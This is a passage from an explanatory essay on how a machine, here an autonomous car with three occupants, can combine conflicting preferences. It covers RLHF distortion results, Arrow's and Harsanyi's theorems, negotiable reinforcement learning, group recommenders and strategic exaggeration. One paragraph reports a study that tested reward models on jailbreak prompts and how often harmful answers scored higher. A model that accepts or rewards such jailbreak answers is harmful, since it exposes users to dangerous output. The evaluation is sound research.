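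Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), which shares one author with the first paper. They trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the starting model tends to give. They analyse a version of RLHF that clips extreme scores. In a representative case, its distortion grows roughly in proportion to β times B, where B is a cap on how far the two sets of answers differ (the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities). If people compare answers drawn from the starting model, the distortion is proportional to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

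The two papers are consistent because the 2025 worst case allows any mismatch and any preferences, while the 2026 result fixes the size of the mismatch and clips the scores. Mismatch matters because an option's Borda score depends on its opponents. A car that asked its occupants about 50 and 160 km/h would learn little that helped it choose between 100 and 110. Both papers still imply that pooling comparisons can substantially reduce a population's welfare when people answer reliably and care to different degrees.

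### Overruling a unanimous preference

At a minimum, people might ask that a learned score never contradict all of them at once. The Bradley-Terry model meets this requirement if each option gets its own independent score. But real systems usually compute scores from features, as the coffee arm does with height and tilt, and Halpern and colleagues recount a 2024 proof by Luise Ge and others that such systems can violate it.

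In an invented example, the car rates rides by pace and smoothness. C values both equally, and A cares only about going slowly. The car asks them to compare the first three rides below in pairs, and C gives two-thirds of the answers for each pair.

| Ride | Pace | Smoothness | Value to C | Value to A | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
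| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | −0.9 | 0.42 |

The best fit puts a weight of about 0.47 on pace and none on smoothness, because pace alone accounts for the first three rides as well as any score can. Ride 4 is a little slower than ride 3 and noticeably smoother. C prefers it because it is smoother and A because it is slower, but the car scores it lower than ride 3. The car's training data had no comparisons involving ride 4, but in the formal proofs the same reversal occurs even when the data includes the unanimous comparison. The method fits all the comparisons together, so large differences that people dispute can outweigh a small difference that everybody agrees on.

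A more flexible formula isn't enough to prevent this. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that the failure can still occur when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or when it comes from a neural network whose parameters are limited in size and whose single hidden layer has any fixed width of at least two.

Hollender and Kraiczy had more success changing the data. If the comparisons cover all combinations of feature differences evenly, and the designer rescales those combinations to the same size, a linear score never contradicts a unanimous preference, provided that at least two people want different things. The occupants would have to compare rides that differ only in smoothness, rides that differ only in pace, and every mixture of the two. Even coverage isn't enough without the rescaling. This guarantee for linear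 scores is idealised, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons a real system would need to come close to it.

Even with perfect data, linear scores can fail a stricter test, pairwise majority consistency, which requires the learned ranking to agree with the majority on every pair whenever some ranking can. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that failing it is always a defect. With two groups of voters, a rule that passes would have to side entirely with a group that makes up 51% of voters, then switch entirely to the other group if that share fell to 49%. In many applications, people might prefer something in between.

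Sometimes no ranking can agree with the majority on every pair. Suppose A ranks three routes X, Y, Z, B ranks them Y, Z, X, and C ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three people then prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Arrow's theorem, in the next section, shows how general this problem is. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use the same proportions in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* to show that no set of scores can reproduce such choices. The best fit gives all three routes the same score, just as it would for one person with no preference.

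Dong and colleagues also found that describing the options in more detail lets the model account for differences that matter to people, but can expose more of these cycles. In their experiments, which included real judgments of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

### From chatbot raters to three occupants

The Borda result and the unanimity failures come from the way scores are fitted, so they hold for any machine, including a car, that fits the same scores to pooled comparisons. The unanimity failures may matter more in a car than in a chatbot, because three people in a car often agree and would notice if the car acted against their shared preference. Hollender and Kraiczy remark that unanimous agreement becomes less likely as the number of raters grows, which is one reason they treat principles such as helpfulness, rather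 than people, as the voters.

The distortion bounds apply less well to a car. They describe large, anonymous populations in which each person may answer only once, whereas a car can collect many answers from the same three people. Gölz and colleagues point out that enough noisy comparisons from one person would reveal how much that person values each option relative to the others. A car that collected such data separately for each occupant could in principle avoid the loss, so the bounds don't predict how badly it would do. The dispute about mismatch concerns systems that must stay near a starting model, so it is relevant to a car only if the car must stay close to a default driving style.

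Unequal participation is probably a bigger problem in cars than in chatbots. A chatbot developer can give every rater the same number of comparisons, but nobody controls how often each person in a car turns down the speed. Cars also have far less data, so proofs that assume unlimited comparisons are little help in predicting what a car will do after five corrections.

### Keeping people apart

The obvious remedy is to record who made each correction, which a shared dial can't do. With a separate control at every seat, the car could keep one estimate of A's preferences and another of C's. A's extra corrections would then make the estimate of A's preferences more precise without giving them more weight.

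Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured how much it helps to know which group each person belongs to. They took people's ratings of four coffees, simulated a single comparison per person for training, and used held-out ratings to check how satisfied each group would be. Their method reduced the average distortion for the worst-off group to 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which ignored the groups. But their method may serve different coffees to different groups. A car can similarly heat each seat differently, but it has to carry everyone at the same speed. Brodkey and colleagues also proved that if group membership is unrelated to preferences, knowing it does not improve the worst case.

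The machine can also keep a model of each person. Halpern and colleagues report that fitting a separate model to every user is infeasible when each gives only a few answers, so researchers describe each user by a few numbers within a shared model. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) infer a hidden variable for each user and make the scores depend on it. The car's owner, C, might have made corrections for years, while A, who is getting a lift, has made three. The car's model of A would then depend mostly on what it had learned from other people, which brings back some of the pooling that modeling each person was meant to avoid.

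One answer per person is not enough to distinguish a population that doesn't care from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views, as *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) and other work have shown. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences under fairly mild conditions. Getting two answers from each occupant is realistic, but the theorem concerns the mix in a large population and does not guarantee an accurate estimate of A's preferences.

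Another approach learns a range of scores for each option instead of one number, without identifying the people who made the judgments. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on chatbot comparisons, half judged on helpfulness and half on avoiding harm, without labeling which were which. In one version of the method, the options explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness half, 77% on the harmlessness half and only 53% on the mixture, so the method correctly detected that the mixed data was missing information.

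Siththaranjan and colleagues then tested the scores on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. With ordinary pooled scores, the harmful answer scored higher 25% of the time. A second version of the method, which sorts scores into categories, did worse at first, at 32%. When the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range, the figure fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary scores. A car that used the bottom of the range would avoid speeds that somebody might hate. But the range wouldn't show who that was, or whether it was wide because A and C disagree or because one passenger answers erratically.

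*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* instead treats the groups' conflicting preferences as separate goals and keeps a varied set of solutions, none of which can be improved for one goal without making it worse for another. In the car example, every speed from 90 to 130 would qualify, so somebody would still have to choose one.

### When disagreement looks like error

The last remedy is to estimate how reliable each person is and give more weight to the reliable ones. *RobotEQ 3.0* does this by asking people the same questions twice. Comparing different people's answers instead would save time, but it would make people with unusual tastes look unreliable. If the three occupants choose between 90 and 100, between 90 and 130, and between 100 and 130, C is outnumbered on two of the three questions, A on one and B on none. C would therefore be rated the least reliable,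 although all three people's answers are perfectly consistent.

The confusion is common. The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists mistakes and disagreement together under "label noise". Halpern and colleagues report that many chatbot developers replace split votes with the majority's answer and discard the rest as noise. Developers who did this would think they were cleaning data, but they would be switching to a different voting rule. In the minibus example, the switch would change the winner from Y to X, because X wins both of its majority contests.

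Pooled answers alone often can't show whether people disagree or are answering at random. Suppose the car is travelling at 110 and asks whether it should speed up, and half the answers are yes. That could be because nobody cares and everyone answers at random, or because C always says yes and A always says no.

Asking identified people the same question more than once can separate error from disagreement. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulates both together, using three groups of 20 raters who want different things from a chatbot and are 80 to 85% consistent within each group. If two people have opposite tastes and each answers according to their own taste 85% of the time, either one will give the same answer to a repeated question about 75% of the time, but the two will agree with each other only about 26% of the time. If both answered at random,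 all of these figures would be 50%.

Telling a firm preference from random answers takes more answers than a short trip provides. A may say "slower" three times in a row, but someone choosing at random between two answers would give the same one three times in a row one time in four. Checking for repeated answers also fails to catch consistent mistakes. If C believes that driving at 130 will save half an hour when it will save five minutes, C will ask for 130 every time, and the car will record a sincere preference. The opposite error happens when A feels fine in the morning and sick by the afternoon. A's answers change for a good reason, but a car that doesn't detect the sickness will rate A as unreliable just when A most needs it to respond to A's corrections.

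Even with unlimited answers from a known person, a machine cannot separate how strongly the person cares from how reliably they answer. In the noisily rational model, the chance of choosing an option depends on β multiplied by the difference in value, and only the product can be recovered from the data. A person who cares twice as much about speed as B gives the same pattern of answers as a person who cares as much as B but answers twice as reliably. Gölz and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that everyone has the same β, which simplifies the proof but is hard to justify for people in a car. Halpern and colleagues mention response time as an extra clue to how strongly people feel, but A may answer slowly because A is nearly indifferent or because A feels sick.

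## Rules for combining preferences that conflict

Suppose the car has learned, despite these difficulties, that A wants 90 km/h, B 100 and C 130. It still has to pick one speed, and several reasonable rules give different answers.

### Six rules for one speed

One approach is to pick the speed with the smallest total loss, but the answer depends on how fast people's discomfort grows as the car gets further from their ideal speed. If each person's loss is the distance between the car's speed and their ideal, the best speed is the median, 100 km/h. Speeding up from 100 to 101 would help C but hurt both A and B by the same amount, and slowing to 99 would help only A. If the loss is the square of the distance, so that being 20 km/h off is four times as bad as being 10 off, the best speed is the mean, about 106.7 km/h.

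Another approach is to choose the speed that is best for whoever is worst off. Here that is 110 km/h, which is 20 km/h from what A and C each want. Any other speed would be further from what one of them wants.

The designer might also decide that some people matter more. If A gets carsick, the car could count A's wish twice in the mean, which gives 102.5, or use an authority ranking that puts A first and drive at 90. Finally, the occupants could draw lots and let the winner choose.

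| Rule | Speed (km/h) | A's distance from ideal | B's distance | C's distance | What the car needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 100 | 10 | 0 | 30 | The order of the three ideals |
| Mean | 106.7 | 16.7 | 6.7 | 23.3 | Each ideal, on a scale that means the same for everyone |
| Smallest worst loss | 110 | 20 | 10 | 20 | The two extreme ideals, on such a scale |
| Mean with A counted twice | 102.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 27.5 | The same as for the mean, and a reason for the extra weight |
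| A decides | 90 | 0 | 10 | 40 | A's ideal |
| Random decider | 90, 100 or 130 | 16.7 on average | 13.3 on average | 23.3 on average | The winner's ideal |

The median favours whoever is in the middle. If A wanted 60 instead of 90, the median would still be 100, and this stability also makes it hard to manipulate. The mean would fall to 96.7, because it gives more influence to people whose wishes are unusual. The worst-loss rule would fall further, to 95. It gives B no influence as long as B's ideal lies between the other two. If A still wanted 90 and nine more passengers boarded a larger vehicle, all wanting 100, this rule would still give 110.

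Drawing lots treats everyone equally beforehand, but the result can be unfair, leaving A or C 40 km/h from their ideal speed. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) observe in *Axiomatic Choice* that fairness before a decision is typically a property of the procedure, while fairness afterwards depends on the outcome. A draw is also a poor way to set a speed, because driving at 106.7 km/h all the time gives A and C the same average distance from their ideals and halves B's. If losses grow with the square of the distance, all three are better off with the constant speed. Lots make more sense when no compromise is possible, as with two routes around a lake.

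The choice of units also affects the result. Over 100 km, the three speeds take about 66.7, 60 and 46.2 minutes. The average time is 57.6 minutes, or about 104 km/h, compared with 106.7 when the speeds are averaged. Applied to times, the worst-loss rule gives about 106 km/h instead of 110. The median is still 100. An engineer who averages speeds is therefore assuming that people's discomfort depends on differences in speed rather than in travel time.

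### Comparing one person's loss with another's

Any rule that adds up people's losses also assumes that those losses are comparable. A speed 10 km/h off their preference might make A ill but only bore C.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain a standard way to measure how strongly one person prefers something. Their example uses fruit, but the method also works for speeds. A's favourite speed gets a utility of 1 and A's least favourite gets 0. A then chooses between 100 km/h for certain and a gamble between the best and worst speeds. If A is indifferent when the gamble has a 90% chance of the best speed, 100 km/h has a utility of 0.9 for A. Gambles thus turn a ranking into numbers, and a prospect's utility is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

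The method does not show how one person's numbers compare with another's. Suppose the car measures these utilities:

| Speed | A | B | C | Total | Total if C's numbers are tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 km/h | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 100 km/h | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 130 km/h | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The best speed is 100 on the original scales and 130 after the tripling. But C would make the same choices either way, including choices between gambles, so the car could not learn from C's behaviour which scale is right.

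The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that adding different people's utilities "seems to make no sense", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) recounts. One response is to scale everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 and add them anyway, an approach that *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls relative utilitarian. A passenger who barely cares then counts as much as one who is about to be sick. The scores also depend on which options are listed. If the car added 50 km/h, C's worst speed would be 50, and 90 would no longer score 0.

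Arrow's view seems too strong for a car. If A is vomiting and C would arrive four minutes late, almost anyone could say whose loss is greater. Comparisons like this are rough and come from outside the preference data, but a designer can use them to set a weight or a limit. They help much less in deciding whether B minds 110 more than C minds 100.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The strongest argument for adding utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, presents what economists now call the social aggregation theorem. It needs three main conditions:

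- Each person ranks gambles by their expected utility, using the same probabilities as everyone else.
- The group's ranking, here the car's, also follows expected utility with those probabilities.
- If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, the car does too. If someone also strictly prefers it, so does the car.

It follows that the car must rank options by a weighted sum:

W = w(A) u(A) + w(B) u(B) + w(C) u(C)

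Each u is one person's utility and each w is a positive weight. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, shows that a weaker third condition gives a weaker result. If the car only has to rate one gamble at least as good as another when everyone else does, some weights can be zero. If it only has to be indifferent between two gambles when everyone else is, some weights can even be negative.

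Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version of the proof is easiest to follow with two people and something each can have separately, such as a seat setting. Let V(a, c) be the car's score when A's setting is worth a to A and C's is worth c to C. Their worst settings are worth 0 and their best 1, and V(0, 0) is 0. Now compare two gambles on a fair coin:

1. On heads, A gets a and C gets c. On tails, both get 0.
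2. On heads, A gets a and C gets 0. On tails, A gets 0 and C gets c.

Each person has a 50% chance of a good setting in either gamble, so both people are indifferent between the gambles, and the car must score them equally. The first gamble scores half of V(a, c), and the second scores half of V(a, 0) plus half of V(0, c). Therefore V(a, c) = V(a, 0) + V(0, c).

When C's setting stays at its worst, only A is affected, so the car has to follow A's preferences. For A, a setting worth a is as good as a gamble that gives the best setting with probability a and the worst otherwise, so V(a, 0) = a × V(1, 0), where V(1, 0) is A's weight. C's weight follows from the same argument, and the car's score is the weighted sum of A's and C's values.

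This proof assumes the car can produce any combination of good and bad outcomes for the two people, which is impossible with a single speed. The theorem still holds without that assumption, but the weights may not be unique. If losses are squared distances, B's preferences are a blend of three parts A's to one part C's. A car that counts everyone equally therefore ranks all speeds, and all gambles on speeds, exactly like a car that ignores B and gives A a weight of 1.75 and C a weight of 1.25. An engineer couldn't tell from the car's choices whether it was counting B equally or ignoring B.

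The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. The designer could count A twice or count everyone once and satisfy its conditions either way. Harsanyi thought that whether the weights have an objective basis depends on how much factual information is available about people. If well-being is comparable between people, it helps to add the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that this principle puts everyone on the same utility scale, but the car still needs information about each person's well-being to apply the principle.

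Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem measure choices between gambles, which need not match well-being. Suppose two people could have 10 and 0 units of well-being, or 5 each. Both outcomes total 10, but if utility is the square root of well-being, the unequal outcome scores about 3.2 and the equal one about 4.5. By adding up utilities, the car would then favour people who are badly off. Following a hint from Sen, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) start by assuming that the total of individual utilities ranks outcomes that involve no risk. If this ranking extends to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions, any observer who accepts those conditions must use a weighted version of the same total. This partly answers Sen's objection, but the result still depends on the weights.

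The worst-loss rule conflicts with the theorem if the car scores each outcome by how well its worst-off passenger does and averages over the possible outcomes. In the seat example, such a car would choose the first gamble, which sometimes makes both people happy, over the second, which always leaves someone with the worst setting, even though neither person would care which it chose. Defenders of the rule can reply that a unanimous view of gambles shouldn't bind the car in the way that a unanimous view of outcomes that are certain does. Others reject the assumption that a group should maximise expected utility at all. Both replies are reasonable, but under either one the car will sometimes rank one gamble above another when all its passengers are indifferent between them.

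### Majority votes and Arrow's theorem

The car could avoid comparing utilities by asking only for rankings. Suppose it must choose between a coast road, a motorway and a road through the villages:

| Occupant | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Coast | Motorway | Village |
| B | Motorway | Village | Coast |
| C | Village | Coast | Motorway |

Majorities prefer the coast to the motorway, the motorway to the villages and the villages to the coast, forming a cycle like the one with routes X, Y and Z earlier. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785.

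If the car holds two votes in a row, their order decides the result. When the first vote is between the coast and the motorway, the coast wins, then loses to the villages. If the motorway is put against the villages first, it wins but then loses to the coast. The route left out of the first vote wins the second. A programmer who lists the options alphabetically on the screen could therefore be choosing the route for every group that disagrees in this way.

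Arrow proved that the problem is not specific to majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that turn people's rankings of at least three options into a group ranking. With a finite group of two or more people, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** it works for any rankings that people might have.
- **Social ordering:** it always produces a consistent ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
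- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** nobody's strict preferences always prevail whatever the others want.

Every familiar rule violates at least one of these conditions. Majority voting can produce cycles, so it fails social ordering. The Borda count fails independence, which is how a pointless detour changed the winner on the minibus. Letting A decide everything violates non-dictatorship. A car that always ranked the motorway first would violate weak Pareto, because it would do so even if every occupant preferred the coast.

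Independence is probably the easiest condition to give up. Under it, the car can't use the fact that A's ranking puts several other routes between the coast and the villages, which might be weak evidence that A cares a lot about the difference. The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that if people's tastes change, there is no reason the new group ranking should resemble the old one in any particular way. Arrow called his conditions value judgments and recognised that meeting all of them is sometimes undesirable.

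Utilities offer another way out, because the theorem covers only rules that use rankings. Adding comparable utilities never produces a cycle, since totals are just numbers. Arrow had excluded utilities because he thought comparing them was meaningless, so this escape is only as good as the comparison. (Sen's liberal paradox has a similar form, but it assigns rights over particular choices instead of requiring independence.)

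### Why speed is easier than routes

Majority voting works well for the three occupants' speeds if each person has one ideal speed and likes other speeds less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. The median, 100 km/h, then beats every other speed in a vote, because A and B prefer it to anything faster and B and C prefer it to anything slower. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting never produces a cycle when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply here because it concerns rules that must work for every possible set of rankings.

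The three routes can't be arranged on a line so that everyone's preferences are single-peaked. If they could, nobody would rank the middle route last, because it would either be their favourite or lie between their favourite and a route further away. But A ranks the villages last, B the coast and C the motorway, so none of the three can be in the middle. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, reaches the same conclusion from Black's result and suggests checking the possible orderings one by one.

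Preferences about speed aren't always single-peaked, even though speeds are numbers. Suppose C has to catch a ferry and will make it only by driving at 130 km/h. Since C would miss it at either 90 or 100, C prefers 90, which saves battery. C's order is then 130, 90, 100. A's is 90, 100, 130. If B finds slow driving more annoying than fast driving, B's order is 100, 130, 90. A and C prefer 90 to 100, A and B prefer 100 to 130, and B and C prefer 130 to 90, so the majority preferences form a cycle again.

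The guarantee can also fail when the car has to settle speed and route together. Someone who likes driving fast on the motorway, for example, may want to go slowly along the coast. Taking a median vote on speed only after the occupants have chosen a route would be sensible, but the result may still depend on which question comes first.

### Taking turns and keeping accounts

If A, B and C often travel together, they could take turns picking the route each day. Over three days, each would get their first, second and third choice once, which is about as fair as the cycle allows.

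Taking turns works less well for speed. Driving at A's ideal of 90 km/h, B's of 100 and C's of 130 on successive days puts the speed a total of 50 km/h away from A's ideal, 40 from B's and 70 from C's. These are the totals that a daily random draw would give on average, but taking turns guarantees them. Driving at the mean of the three speeds every day gives A and C the same totals and reduces B's to 20. If discomfort grows faster than the difference in speed, all three would prefer the daily compromise.

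The car could instead keep a running score and favour whoever has the fewest points. An occupant gets two points when the car takes their first choice of route, one for their second and none for their third. On the first day the car takes the coast, which gives A two points, C one and B none. On the second day it takes the motorway, B's favourite, so A now has three points, B two and C one. On the third day it takes the villages, C's favourite, and everybody has three points.

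This resembles what considerate friends do without counting, and it handles irregular trips better than a fixed rota. But it brings back the comparison problem, because someone has to decide how many points a bad route is worth. A long holiday drive should presumably count for more than a trip to the shops. A passenger who rides only once can't be given a better route next time, so they arguably deserve more weight now. In *Group modeling*, the computer scientist Judith Masthoff (2004) similarly proposes that when someone watching television with a group has to leave early, as a child might, their preferences should count for more while they are there.

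### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities, but people in a car often don't. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) studied a machine that acts on behalf of several people, called its principals, who have different beliefs. They built on a result from earlier that year in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), and proved that fixed weights can be worse for every principal, by that principal's own estimate, than weights that change with events.

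Suppose only A and C are in the car, approaching a bridge. A is 80% sure the bridge is clear, and C is 80% sure it is jammed. They need to agree now on a speed for the open road beyond it, and the traffic on the bridge doesn't affect how fast either of them wants to go there. Each values their own preferred speed at 10, a compromise at 6 and the other person's speed at 0.

They could agree on the compromise, which is worth 6 to each. Or they could agree that the car will drive at A's speed if the bridge is clear and at C's if it is jammed. A and C each expect this to be worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Both therefore prefer to bet the car's speed on whether the bridge is clear, although they can't both be right about it.

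At best, fixed weights produce this plan by breaking a tie. With equal weights, the compromise scores 6 and either person's speed scores 5, whatever the traffic. The car would choose A's speed if A's weight were above 0.6, but it would then do so even when the bridge was jammed. If A's weight were exactly 0.6, the car could choose either A's speed or the compromise, but C would never expect more than 6.

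A Pareto-optimal policy, one that nobody can improve for one person without making it worse for another, needs weights that move. In Critch and Russell's theorem, the car multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that the person's beliefs had given to whatever the car has since observed. It then chooses the action with the largest weighted sum, using each person's own beliefs to estimate how good the action is for them:

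w(A) × P(A)(observations) × E(A)[u(A)] + w(C) × P(C)(observations) × E(C)[u(C)]

P(A) is the probability A assigns to the observations, and E(A) is the utility A would expect after seeing them. If the car's earlier actions affect what it sees, the probabilities take those actions as given. If the starting weights are equal and the bridge is clear, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and C's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. A's speed now scores 8, the compromise 6 and C's speed 2, so the car drives at 90.

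If A were right about a second bridge in the same way, A's share would rise to about 94%. When both people have the same beliefs, they assign equal probabilities, so the weights don't change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested this with a simulated agent on a grid. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ground was slippery, so each move had a 20% chance of failing. When every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight successes in a row. Under the second principal's beliefs, eight straight successes had a probability of only about 17%, so the first principal's weight had grown about sixfold relative to the second's. On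 slippery ground, the first failed move reduced the first principal's weight to zero, because that person had thought failure impossible.

That outcome is worrying in a car, because an overconfident passenger could lose all influence over the rest of the trip after one wrong prediction. Desai and colleagues also ran 100 simulations from each point on the agent's path to estimate how the losing principal would see its prospects. The estimates fell sharply once the weights had moved, and the researchers acknowledge that a losing party may be tempted to stop cooperating. In the car, C could turn the speed back up. The theorem assumes that the principals choose a policy beforehand and then leave the machine alone. Critch and Russell left to future work the case where principals keep some control, which includes occupants who can correct the car.

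A deeper objection to a machine honouring an agreement of this kind is that people can agree on a plan because their disagreements about facts and about values happen to cancel out. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity in a paper that he wrote in 1997 and that became influential long before its publication (Mongin 2016).

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two men who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Both therefore prefer to fight, but at least one of them must be badly mistaken. Gilboa and colleagues argue that the men's agreement is no reason for society to approve of the duel, though they don't argue that society must stop it.

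They propose respecting unanimity only when people agree about the probabilities involved. They prove that the group's utilities and beliefs must then each be a weighted combination of those of its members. With equal weights, the car would put the chance of a clear bridge at 50%. The bet would be worth only 5 to each person, so the car would choose the compromise.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose a different test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. They argue that because beliefs can be wrong and tastes can't, a unanimous preference is convincing only if some single set of beliefs could justify it for everyone. The bridge bet fails this test. If both occupants put the chance of a clear bridge at p, A expects 10p and C expects 10 − 10p. Those add up to 10, so they can't both be more than 6, as the test would require.

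Both repairs have problems. *Bayesian social aggregation* warns that people may agree on a probability only because each has different private information, and a rule that trusts their agreement would then be mistaken. Billot and Vergopoulos (2014) object that weakening the unanimity condition can let a group act against what all its members want.

The case against automatic bets seems stronger for a car. If A has a good record of predicting traffic, that is a reason to trust A's predictions about traffic, but not to let A set the speed. Occupants who want to bet can say so, and the car can carry out their agreement. It shouldn't infer a bet from their beliefs and leave C to find out after the bridge.

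### What groups accept

None of these theorems tells a designer which rule people would find fair. Masthoff investigated this in three experiments on choosing television clips for a group. The basic example has three viewers who rate ten clips from 1 to 10. Four of the clips are enough to see the problem:

| Clip | John | Adam | Mary | Average | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 | 7.0 | 1 |
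| E | 10 | 7 | 9 | 8.7 | 7 |
| F | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8.7 | 8 |
| H | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7.7 | 6 |

If each viewer votes for their favourites, clip A comes first of the ten. Ranking by average puts it sixth. The least-misery strategy, which ranks clips by their lowest rating, puts it last because Adam hates it. Masthoff uses a similar case to argue against always choosing the option that wins every majority vote. An option rated 10, 1 and 10 beats one rated 9, 9 and 9 by two votes to one, but it makes one person miserable for a small gain to the others.

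In the first experiment, people saw the individual ratings and chose a sequence of clips for the group. They used the average, least misery, and average without misery, which rules out anything somebody strongly dislikes and then takes the average. They cared about fairness and about sparing individuals from misery. Lecture slides from TU Wien explain the same strategies using the same ratings. In the car example, if the chosen speed must be within 25 km/h of everyone's ideal, average without misery would allow speeds from 105 to 115 km/h. The mean of 106.7 would be allowed, but the median of 100 would be too far from C's ideal.

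In the second experiment, people judged how satisfied they would be with sequences produced by different strategies. Five strategies seemed to satisfy every member of the group. People adjusted for some viewers giving higher ratings than others, and treated the same difference between two ratings as larger in some parts of the scale than in others. They also cared more than Masthoff had expected about showing each person their favourite clip, even when it made somebody else miserable. The first and last clips mattered especially. Later evaluation favoured multiplying the ratings, so that a low rating counts heavily against an option but the lowest doesn't decide the result alone. Multiplying puts F just ahead of E, by 648 to 630.

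In the third experiment, watching one clip could change how people rated another, through mood and related subject matter. If the same happens in cars, an occupant who has just lost the argument about the route may be harder to please about the speed, and simple point totals would not reflect that.

The results support a rule that uses averages but protects people from very bad outcomes. They also give some support to taking turns, since people valued letting everyone have a favourite. But participants were judging television clips from a table of ratings. Being carsick for an hour is worse than watching a boring clip for a minute or so, so there is more reason to limit the worst loss in a car. The preference for giving each person a favourite may carry over to music and routes better than to speed, where a compromise is always available.

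Other systems have combined preferences differently. MusicFX selected background music for whoever was exercising in a company gym, and Intrigue recommended sights to tourist groups, giving extra weight to the preferences of children and disabled people. Masthoff notes that nobody had tested whether another strategy would have worked better in either system. *TV program recommendation for multiple viewers based on user profile merging* (2006) merges viewers' profiles into the one with the smallest total distance from them. In its evaluation, the merged profile reflected the preferences of most members, which is a success if the aim is to satisfy the majority but a problem for anyone in the minority.

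*Consensus Determination System for Autonomous Vehicle Shared Ride Conditions* (2024), a US patent application, applies several of these rules to strangers sharing a driverless car. It covers temperature, lighting, sound volume, the type of music and how much the passengers want to talk. The car could follow the majority or average the passengers' preferences. It could also weight the average by each passenger's status, place in the queue, length of ride or health. Alternatively, the passengers could play a game and let the winner decide. The car would recalculate the settings when someone gets in or out.

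The application proposes these rules but gives no evidence that passengers would accept any of them. Majority choice doesn't work when three people want three different things. Weighting by health has a clear rationale, but weighting by status would need a much better defence, especially if it let a frequent customer make everyone else cold. Perhaps the most useful idea in the application is to match passengers before the ride. If a company put A in a car with other people who like a quiet, warm cabin, there would be smaller differences to average, but this wouldn't help a family that has to travel together.

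## Exaggerated corrections and rules that resist them

All the rules in the last section depend on what A, B and C really want. But once people work out how the car combines their wishes, some of them can get a speed they like better by misstating what they want.

### How averaging rewards exaggeration

Suppose the car asks each occupant for a speed between 40 and 130 km/h and drives at the mean. If everyone answers honestly, it drives at 106.7. A wants 90 and can get it by stating 40. B then finds the car too slow and can raise it to 100 by stating 130.

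| | A states | B states | C states | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 90 | 100 | 130 | 106.7 |
| A exaggerates | 40 | 100 | 130 | 90 |
| B responds | 40 | 130 | 130 | 100 |

Now nobody can gain by changing their statement, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. B has the speed B wants. A would like to go slower but is already at the bottom of the scale, and C would like to go faster but is already at the top. The car's records are badly wrong, because they show that A wants to drive very slowly on the motorway and that B likes speed as much as C does.

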